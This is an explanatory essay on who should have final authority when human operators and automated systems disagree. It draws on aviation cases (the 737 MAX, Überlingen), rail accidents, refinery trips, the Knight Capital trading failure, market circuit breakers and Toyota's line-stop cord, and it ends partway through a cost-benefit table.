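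## Who has the last word when person and machine disagree

The computers on flight 447, an Airbus A330, would have prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft, however hard they pulled on the stick, until its airspeed readings failed. A pilot who pulls hard enough can stall a Boeing 777. Both manufacturers expected pilots and computers to disagree occasionally and decided in advance which would have the final say. Railways, refineries and factories have to make the same choice.

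### How designers settle it

On most Airbus airliners, "envelope protection" keeps the aircraft within fixed limits of pitch, bank, speed and load. For the angle at which the wing meets the air, the rule in simplified form is:

angle the computers aim for = the smaller of (angle the pilot asks for, highest safe angle)

When an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the aircraft at the highest safe angle of attack. They also limit bank to 67 degrees. Pilots can pass these limits only if they switch computers off or a failure puts the aircraft into a reserve mode. The Boeing 777 has softer limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, its control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. Supporters of soft limits usually argue that a pilot may need to overstress the aircraft to miss a mountain. But an Airbus pilot can pull fully back at once without fear of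 stalling, which may be the better way to miss it.

Train protection follows a different rule:

brakes on = driver brakes OR automatic protection brakes

Either the person or the machine can stop the train, and neither can keep it moving if the other stops it. If the machine stops the train unnecessarily, the passengers usually arrive a few minutes late.

A refinery trip also acts in one direction, by cutting off fuel or feed. Engineers often give it three sensors and have it act when two of them pass the limit, so that one false reading can't shut the plant down. If a sensor fails about once in 20 years (an invented figure) and technicians test it every year, each failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the sensor is dead about 2.5% of the time. With three such sensors, the chance that at least two are dead is about 0.2%. If technicians test only every ten years, a single sensor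 is dead more than 20% of the time. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, which isn't true if the same technician has calibrated all three wrongly.

Authority can also depend on the situation. A cold plant's flows and temperatures are outside the normal limits, so operators have to bypass some automatic trips to start it. The operator has the last word during start-up, after which the trips can override the operator again.

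### Trains that brake by themselves

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people, including the Metrolink driver, and injured about 102 passengers, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. The driver had sent a text message 22 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that texting had distracted him from the signal, and that positive train control, the American form of automatic protection, would have stopped his train before the signal.

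The NTSB had been calling for this technology since 1970, one of its board members wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013). Cost was one obstacle. After the collision, the same newspaper's *Technology exists to keep trains apart* reported a federal estimate of more than US$2.3 billion to equip 100,000 miles of track, of which about 4,000 miles already had it. Congress ordered the railways to install it by the end of 2015, then extended the deadline, and they finished in December 2020. In the meantime, eight people died in Philadelphia in 2015, when a train entered an 80 km/h curve at 171 km/h, and three died at DuPont, Washington, in 2017, when another took a 48 km/h curve at 126 km/h. Working automatic protection would have slowed both trains.

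Speed on a curve also caused the derailment near Santiago de Compostela in Spain on 24 July 2013, which killed about 80 people. The train reached a curve with an 80 km/h limit at 179 km/h. Sideways force grows with the square of speed, so it was about five times the force at the limit. The driver had been on the phone to the train's conductor for about 100 seconds. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 1.3 kilometres to slow from 200 km/h to 80. At 200 km/h it covers that distance in 23 seconds, so the call was easily long enough for him to miss the braking point.

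Nobody had deliberately given this driver the last word over his speed. The modern European protection system ended before the curve, and the operator had switched it off on these trains anyway because of reliability problems. The older system could stop a train at a red signal but didn't enforce the speed limit on the approach to this curve. Soon after the accident, Spain's rail infrastructure company installed beacons there that brake any train going too fast.

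The accidents that automatic protection has prevented are hard to count, because automatic braking doesn't prove that a collision would have followed. British accident records offer an indirect measure. For decades, a horn in the cab warned drivers of signals at caution or danger, and the train braked by itself only if the driver failed to press a button. Drivers on busy lines pressed it constantly, and one who pressed it out of habit could carry on through a red signal. Between 1989 and 1999, seven collisions after trains passed red signals killed people, the last of them at Ladbroke Grove, where 31 people died. By the end of 2003, the railways had fitted the riskier signals with a system whose braking the driver can't cancel by pressing a button in this way. There were no such fatal collisions in the 20 years from 2004 to 2023. At the old rate, the chance of 20 years without one would have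 been about three in a million.

Driver training improved over the same period, so the new system wasn't the only cause of the improvement, but there is still strong evidence that it helped. Automatic braking is limited by how well the wheels grip the rails. In October 2024 a passenger died near Talerddig in Wales after a train slid past its stopping point on slippery rails and hit another train.

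### Would a trip have prevented Texas City?

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. They pumped liquid in for about three hours with the outlet valve shut. The tower was about 52 metres tall and normally held about 2 metres of liquid. Shortly after 1 p.m. it held about 48 metres. The operators' gauge covered only the bottom 3 metres or so, and it showed a level below 3 metres and falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum filled and liquid shot out of the stack like a geyser, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB (2025)). The vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

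BP's investigation stressed that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". The two explanations are compatible, but the board's is more useful to an engineer. Operators had overfilled another tower in the same unit in 1994. Over the following decade, the unit had eight serious incidents with its drum and stack, and BP investigated three of them.

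The tower had no automatic shutdown for high liquid level. Whether one would have helped depends on which sensor triggered it. A shutdown wired to the operators' gauge would have cut the feed during the night, when the reading neared the top of its range. But operators regularly filled the tower past that point during start-ups to avoid running it too low, so they would probably have bypassed such a shutdown. The tower also had a separate high-level switch, connected only to an alarm, but the alarm failed to sound, so a shutdown wired to that switch would have failed too.

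A regularly tested independent sensor, set above the level that operators used in start-ups, would very probably have stopped the overfilling. The limit didn't need to be precise, because any height from about 5 to 40 metres would have distinguished an ordinary start-up from this one. A false trip would have delayed BP's start-up.

The alternative is to rely on operators to shut the plant down themselves. At the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, more than 3,700 alarms sounded in the 12 hours before a release of naphtha caught fire and killed two employees. Chemistry World reports that the Chemical Safety Board found the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, and that the refinery did not shut down in time.

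### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the best-known case against machine authority, although its pilots formally had the last word. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how it handled when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle was steep, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser, usually with a thumb switch, which they call trimming.

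In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected commands could move it to its limit. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was operating.

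MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Boeing had classed a false activation as "major", the category below "hazardous", and a major failure did not require a second sensor. Boeing chose this class because it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and trim the aircraft back fully. In the simulator, it tested false activations of up to 0.6 degrees but not 2.5, and it left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

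Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook for most of the flight, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and heights. Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training had covered MCAS, the software that then began to push the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up about 20 times in five minutes while the first officer searched for and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too briefly each time, and by the end he was pulling on the column with a force of 103 pounds (about 47 kg). The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

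A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They landed safely after using two switches that cut off electric power to the stabiliser. Like the crew of flight 610, they had pulled against the nose-down movement within seconds, much as Boeing had assumed. But it took them 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to work out what to switch off. They didn't mention the switches or the shaking column in their report to maintenance, so the next crew had to deal with the fault without that information.

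After the accident, regulators ordered airlines to give MAX pilots Boeing's instructions for using the switches but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 needed those instructions on 10 March 2019. Just after take-off from Addis Ababa, the plane's left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) reconstructs what followed. In the table, lower stabiliser numbers mean more nose-down trim. The setting at take-off was 5.6 units.

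| Time after MCAS first activated | What happened | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 seconds | MCAS trimmed the nose down | 2.1 units |
| 22 to 37 seconds | MCAS trimmed down again, and the captain trimmed up | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | The crew used the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 43 seconds | MCAS sent a third command, which had no effect | 2.3 |
| 1 minute 56 seconds | The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working | 2.3 |
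| 3 minutes 11 seconds | The crew had restored power and trimmed up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS trimmed down for the fourth time | 1.0 |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | The recordings ended | |

This crew found the right switches in 38 seconds, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' thumb switches and left the stabiliser where it was, with the nose trimmed well down. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside their seats by hand. According to the Aviation Safety Network, that failed because the wheel needed too much force. Both pilots were already pulling on the column, with an average force of 94 pounds. They restored electric power, probably to get their own trim back, but this also let MCAS move the stabiliser again, and all 157 people on board died.

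Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The NTSB noted that Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months earlier, and it argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French agency BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated. These criticisms have some merit. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, and the airspeed rose from 267 knots when MCAS first activated to about 367 when the crew restored power to the electric trim. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed, so at the higher speed the tail pushed the nose down almost twice as hard for the same trim setting.

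Even so, the criticism of the crew partly supports the case against the design. The pilots' power to overrule the machine was weak if it worked only when the two of them diagnosed the fault, slowed down and trimmed in the right order, all within a couple of minutes and amid false alarms. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration had estimated that without a software change there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

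Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't counter it with the column. The last change matters most for authority, because a pilot can now overcome MCAS by pulling back on the column, which is what the crews in both crashes did first.

### Überlingen and the rule for collision warnings

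On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. It calculates the time until two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. At that height, it warns the crew when about 50 seconds remain and tells them to climb or descend at about 35. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so that if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

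A Swiss controller noticed late that a Tupolev and a Boeing were on a collision course. He was alone, working at two screens, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's pilots argued briefly about theirs. The controller, who didn't know about either TCAS command, repeated his instruction, and they kept descending. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on both.

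The rules at the time were unclear about whom to obey, and the Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller as the main safeguard and TCAS as a backup. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar contradiction, leaving about 100 people hurt, and Japan had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to review the rules. In 2003 the organisation made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's flight path.

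Even a crew with excellent judgment should obey TCAS, because the safe direction depends on what the other aircraft does. TCAS sends the two aircraft in opposite directions, but if one crew instead follows a controller who hasn't heard the TCAS instructions, both aircraft may well go the same way, as they did at Überlingen. Only the rules give TCAS this authority, since on most aircraft a pilot still has to move the controls. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot.

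### Safety interlocks that workers bypass

Factory workers can sometimes override an interlock, which stops a machine when someone opens its guard. The interlock usually detects the opening through a switch on the door that changes position. A worker can hold the switch closed with tape, a magnet or a spare key, and the machine keeps running with the guard open.

A survey published by the German accident insurers' federation in 2006 estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. It attributed about a quarter of accidents at such machines to bypassing. These figures are rough because they rely on what safety specialists reported, and they may not apply to other industries or to machines built since. They still suggest that bypassing was too common in those workshops to blame on a few reckless people.

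People in the survey said bypassing the interlock let them work faster, see the workpiece better or find faults while the machine was moving. Suppose a machine jams ten times in an eight-hour shift, and stopping and restarting it with the interlock takes three minutes longer each time (invented figures). The worker loses half an hour, about 6% of the shift. If managers set output targets that assume no lost time, they are in effect asking workers to bypass the interlock.

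Stronger locks help a little, but a mechanic who has to watch a moving part will probably find a way around them. A better remedy is a slow mode that lets the mechanic run the machine with the guard open while holding down a switch. The international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, now includes a method for estimating workers' incentive to defeat them. Refineries can do the equivalent by counting how often operators bypass each trip and for how long. If operators bypass a trip in every start-up, either its limit is wrong or it needs a different one for start-ups.

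### When the machine should win

These cases differ in four ways that seem to matter.

| System | Sensing | Limit | Result of a false intervention | What people can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train protection | Track equipment and the train's own speed | Permitted speed | The train stops | Permitted speed, on modern displays |
| High-level trip | Separate level sensor, if tested | One height | The start-up stops | Which limit tripped |
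| MCAS as first built | One angle sensor | Angle that varies with flight conditions | The nose drops, repeatedly | A turning trim wheel |
| TCAS | Signals between aircraft | Time until they meet | A short climb or descent | Spoken instruction and traffic display |
| Machine guard | Door switch | Open or shut | Lost production | Usually obvious |

The harm done by a false intervention probably matters most. A machine should have the last word if the harm it prevents when people are wrong exceeds the harm it does when it is wrong. Suppose automatic braking stops 2,000 trains a year for no reason, at US$1,000 each, and prevents one US$50 million collision every five years. The false stops cost US$2 million a year and the braking saves US$10 million, so it is worth having even though nearly all its interventions are mistakes. MCAS had no such margin, because a single false reading could bring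 down an aircraft.

This is also why railways can let automatic protection overrule a driver who wants to go but shouldn't let it overrule one who wants to stop. At Fort Totten, the system failed to detect a train, and only the operator's emergency brake could still slow the train behind it.

Better sensing reduces false interventions, but extra sensors are not enough if the software handles their data badly. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 with three angle-of-attack sensors pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight computers failed to filter out brief spikes of false data from a faulty unit. Such flaws are easier to find in advance in a system that acts at a simple limit. An engineer can test a high-level trip by raising the level, whereas a test of MCAS would have had to cover different speeds, repeated activations and pilots busy with other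 alarms.

Of the four, visibility would have cost Boeing the least to improve. Boeing intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error meant the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have appeared on the flight before the accident. The crew would probably have reported it to the engineers, whose manual included instructions to check the sensor in response to that alert.

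## Stopping an automated system

An operator can stop a process without knowing how to correct it. Someone who cuts the fuel to a furnace doesn't have to choose between 348°C and 354°C. But the system has to reach a safe state, one it can stay in without causing harm, within the time budget.

### What counts as a safe state

A stopped train is usually safe, because the signals keep other trains away and the passengers can wait. Exceptions are mostly due to where the train stops. In November 1996 a shuttle train carrying lorries was on fire in the Channel Tunnel. The emergency plan was to drive a burning train out at the far end, but a warning light indicated a second fault and the driver stopped inside the tunnel. Smoke surrounded the people on board until they could escape, but they all survived.

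A refinery can shut down too, but shutting down has its own risks. Heavy oil can set in the pipes as it cools, joints that were tight at 350°C can start to leak, and the flare has to burn gas that the plant would otherwise have processed. Operators then have to restart the plant, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart. They therefore have safety reasons to hesitate as well as financial ones.

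An aircraft in flight can't stop, and switching off the autopilot only returns control to the pilots. The nearest runway can be three hours away over an ocean, so designers duplicate the important equipment to keep the aircraft flying after a failure.

An exchange can halt a market almost instantly, but traders still have the positions they held before the halt. Suppose a trader owns shares worth US$10 million and has sold index futures of the same value, so that a loss on one roughly cancels a gain on the other. If the exchange halts the shares but not the futures, and the futures rise by 5%, the trader has to pay US$500,000 on the futures and can't sell any shares to raise the money.

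A stop can also be safe for one part of a system but harmful to the rest, as when power plants disconnected themselves during the Iberian blackout.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent order was filled. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on how SMARS went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied these findings.

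The trouble began with Power Peg, old code that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

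Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

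Senior staff at Knight noticed when the market opened that a large position was building up in an internal account. The account had a limit of US$2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also collected positions from other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

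Technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They reasonably suspected the latest change, and in one attempt to fix the problem they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That code had kept the old program, Power Peg, from running on those servers, so further customer orders now set off Power Peg there as well.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about US$3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about US$3.15 billion in 74 others. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's limit. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, Knight would have passed the limit within the first second. It lost over US$460 million, or about US$10 million a minute.

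Knight had staff present, some of them senior, who saw the problem early. They did not know its cause, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system before finding the cause. The SEC does not suggest that they lacked the authority to stop trading. Disconnecting SMARS would have inconvenienced customers, since it handled at least 1% of US share trading. But if the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about US$50 million.

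Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had certain strategies that shut down automatically when their losses or gains passed a limit. In October 2011 a different desk had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly US$7.5 million. Knight then changed the controls on that system without reviewing those on its other systems. The SEC (2013) announced a US$12 million settlement over the SMARS failure, its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

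### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, an automatic stop in trading came just before the market recovered. US share prices were already falling that day amid worries about Greek debt when a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about US$4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other algorithms passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

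The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures. They published their final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade press summary, gives the main numbers. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In total, investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought only 50,000. Short-term traders had to buy the remaining contracts, which they didn't want to hold for long.

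At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. This "stop logic" acts when a chain of automatic orders could push the price too far at once. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the report, as quoted in Drum (2010). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. In their slides from that May, published by the SEC (2010), the two regulators also date the rebound from the pause.

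CME has an interest in praising its own mechanism, and one episode can't rule out that the market was about to turn anyway. But the seller's behaviour supports the case for the pause. The program kept running until 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while prices rose. The recovery evidently didn't depend on that seller stopping. More likely, the pause gave buyers a chance to come back. Most of them must have been computers, since the pause lasted only five seconds, barely long enough for a person to read the screen.

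The pause applied only to the futures. Many firms that normally bought and sold individual shares had their own automatic stops that took them out of the market when prices moved too far. These stops protected each firm but left few real buyers, and some shares traded for a penny against placeholder orders that nobody expected to be filled.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. The final report stressed the fund manager's sale and found no manipulation. One trading firm, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, denied that its sales had been disruptive and pointed out that the price rose while it was selling. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that differing rules across the exchanges had made the crash worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large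 orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but he had switched off his main program minutes before the steepest fall, so he was probably a contributor at most.

### Limits, switches and circuit breakers

Several kinds of control can now stop trading, and nearly all of them act without waiting for a person.

| Control | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order exceeds the firm's limit on price or size | That order |
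| Kill switch | A member of staff, or a program that monitors losses | New orders, and orders still open |
| US single-stock band | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | That share, for five minutes |
| US market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close | All shares, for 15 minutes |
| The same, final level | It falls 20% | All shares, for the rest of the day |
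| Korean "sidecar" | Index futures fall 5% for a minute | Program selling, for five minutes |
| Korean market-wide circuit breaker | The index falls 8% or 15% for a minute | All shares, for 20 minutes |
| The same, final level | It falls 20% | All shares, for the rest of the day |

InvestorPlace's *Stock Market Trading Temporarily Halted Monday, S&P 500 Falls 7%* (2020) gives the US thresholds for market-wide halts and covers the first of the four in March 2020. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) gives the Korean thresholds. During a 20-minute Korean halt, traders can cancel orders but not enter new ones, and an auction sets prices before normal trading resumes. Shares in American funds that hold Korean stocks may keep trading throughout, and their prices can drift from the value of those stocks.

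The single-stock controls changed after early experience. The version the SEC approved in June 2010 stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010), so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. Since 2013 the exchanges have instead refused trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, typically 5% either way for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. Trading stops only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

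Market controls of this kind can't replace a firm's own limits. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake. In 75 of them, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. A price band could easily have missed much of the trading in the other 79. A kill switch would have stopped the trading, but only once somebody used it. It cancels open orders but doesn't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought.

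### The rules and how firms follow them

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

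The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is more specific. Article 15 requires five pre-trade controls. Three limit an order's price, value and volume, and a fourth limits how many messages a firm can send. The fifth switches off a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times, until a designated person switches it back on. This combination of an automatic stop and a human decision to restart comes closest to what Knight needed. Article 12 requires a kill switch that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes in its summary of the British version.

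Most European firms have these controls, but their quality varies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators checked them in 2024, after the Citigroup error set off the 2022 crash. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls the way firms set up and govern the controls "often divergent and not always robust".

The briefing is non-binding guidance, but some of it is precise. Traders shouldn't be able to get past a hard block by splitting an order. Overriding a soft warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. ESMA also says a firm should consider testing again after revising the kill switch's logic or retraining a machine-learning component, among other changes.

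Britain's regulator, the FCA, was somewhat more positive. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At some firms, though, no one was clearly responsible for the controls, compliance staff understood them poorly, or tests covered too few market conditions. The FCA required two firms to give formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

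The FCA worked mainly from the firms' own assessments and documents, along with meetings. Its published findings don't mention kill switches, so they are little help in judging how quickly staff could stop a faulty algorithm. A supervisor could test this directly by starting a misbehaving program on a test system, without warning, and timing how long the people on duty took to disconnect it.

### South Korea's halts in 2026

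Market-wide circuit breakers have halted trading unusually often in South Korea. The halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth of the year for the main KOSPI index and the twelfth ever, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026), so only six came before 2026. Another followed on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts it as the year's tenth, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) as the eleventh.

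Prices followed no consistent pattern after these halts. On 8 June the index had recovered part of its loss by late morning, according to Financial Express' *Why did South Korea's KOSPI Index crash today?*. UA.News' *South Korea's Kospi falls 8%; halts triggered on Kospi and Kosdaq* reports that trading stopped at 12:38 on 15 October and that the index was still down 8.13% at 13:17. It closed 7.57% lower. On 6 November the exchange had to curb program selling soon after trading resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The index fell as much as 8.7% that day and closed down 6.02%, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*.

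These halts don't show whether prices would have fallen further without them, but they suggest that 20 minutes is not enough to change investors' minds about bad news, such as the news on 6 November about American spending on AI data centres. The case for a halt is stronger when prices fall because buyers have briefly disappeared, as in May 2010. The exchange can't tell which is happening when the index has fallen 8%, so it stops trading in both cases.

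The sidecar is narrower, since it suspends only program selling and lets people keep trading. The exchange used it on 23 November for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). In the US, the S&P 500 lost 4.36% on 5 November, its worst fall since April 2025, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026). The fall did not reach any market-wide threshold.

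### Can a halt speed up the selling?

Economists call this objection the magnet effect. If the Korean index is down 7.5%, someone who needs cash today may sell immediately for fear that trading will halt at 8%. Enough of these sales push the loss to 8%, so a halt meant to calm the market hastens its fall.

The best-known example of a trading halt that may have sped up a fall is from China. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the first halt came 12 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of trading. Chinese shares kept falling that month after the suspension, so the breaker was not the only cause, but the speed of the final drop is hard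 to explain unless traders were rushing to sell before the market closed.

Other evidence is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits on individual shares in Taiwan and found that prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one. A working group of US exchanges and other market participants examined the four halts of March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect, though the exchanges were partly judging their own system. In South Korea, about three and a half hours separated the sidecar from the full halt on both 7 July and 15 October. A gap that long is some evidence against a rush to sell before the halt, but it doesn't show how traders behaved in the last few minutes before the threshold.

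The gap between the thresholds for the first halt and for closing for the day probably matters. It was two percentage points in China, compared with 13 in the US and 12 in South Korea. A trader who has just sat through a halt at 5% and expects the market to close at 7% has a strong reason to sell at once, which a wider gap weakens but doesn't remove.

### The cord on Toyota's assembly line

Market halts are mostly automatic, but in Toyota's factories any worker on the assembly line can begin the process of stopping it. A worker who finds a bolt that won't tighten, for example, pulls a cord above the line or, in some plants, presses a button. A light comes on, a tune plays and the team leader walks over. The line keeps moving at first. If the leader solves the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, they cancel the call and production continues. Otherwise the line stops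 automatically at that point, when the workers at the other stations have finished their tasks.

The line therefore stops unless somebody decides that it can go on. At Knight, trading continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

Stopping is easier for the Toyota worker than for Knight's technicians for several reasons. A car on a stationary conveyor is safe. The worker can see the bolt and doesn't have to explain why it won't tighten. If the line produces a car a minute and the worker pulls the cord after 20 seconds, the leader has 40 seconds to help. People also pull the cord routinely, so nobody has to use it for the first time in an emergency.

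A mistaken stop also costs little. Suppose that a one-minute stop costs US$500 and a fault that leaves the line costs US$5,000 to repair later (invented figures). Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%, so a sensible worker will often pull the cord when nothing is wrong. Managers have to accept these false alarms, because workers who are blamed for them will stop pulling the cord.

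The cord's contribution is difficult to measure. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed General Motors plant in Fremont, California, with many of its former workers, and quality improved greatly. But Toyota had also changed the training, the teams and the way managers treated staff. Many of Toyota's machines also stop themselves when they detect a fault, an idea that goes back to looms that stopped when a thread broke.

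A trading firm making 1,500 trades a second couldn't wait for someone to walk over, but it could also make stopping the default. When an account passed its limit, the router would disconnect after ten seconds unless a supervisor cancelled the countdown. At the average rate of Knight's losses, those ten seconds would have cost about US$1.7 million. The countdown would have to be rare, or supervisors would start cancelling it out of habit, as British train drivers did with the warning horn.

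## Whether a person and an algorithm together do better than the algorithm alone

In all five jobs, from approving to stopping, a person works with an algorithm that could act alone. The person prevents some harm by catching the algorithm's errors and causes some by blocking actions that were right. The pair does better than the algorithm alone only if the person prevents more harm than they cause.

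### When objections are worth their cost

A person helps if:

error rate × share of errors caught × harm averted per error > rate of correct actions × share wrongly blocked × harm per needless block

As a hypothetical example, suppose the refinery's program proposes a million set-point changes over several years and gets 1 in 1,000 of them wrong. The operators catch 90% of the errors but also block 2% of the correct changes.

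| Program's proposal | Operators allow it | Operators block it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (1,000) | 100 | 900 |
| Right (999,000) | 979,020 | 19,980 |

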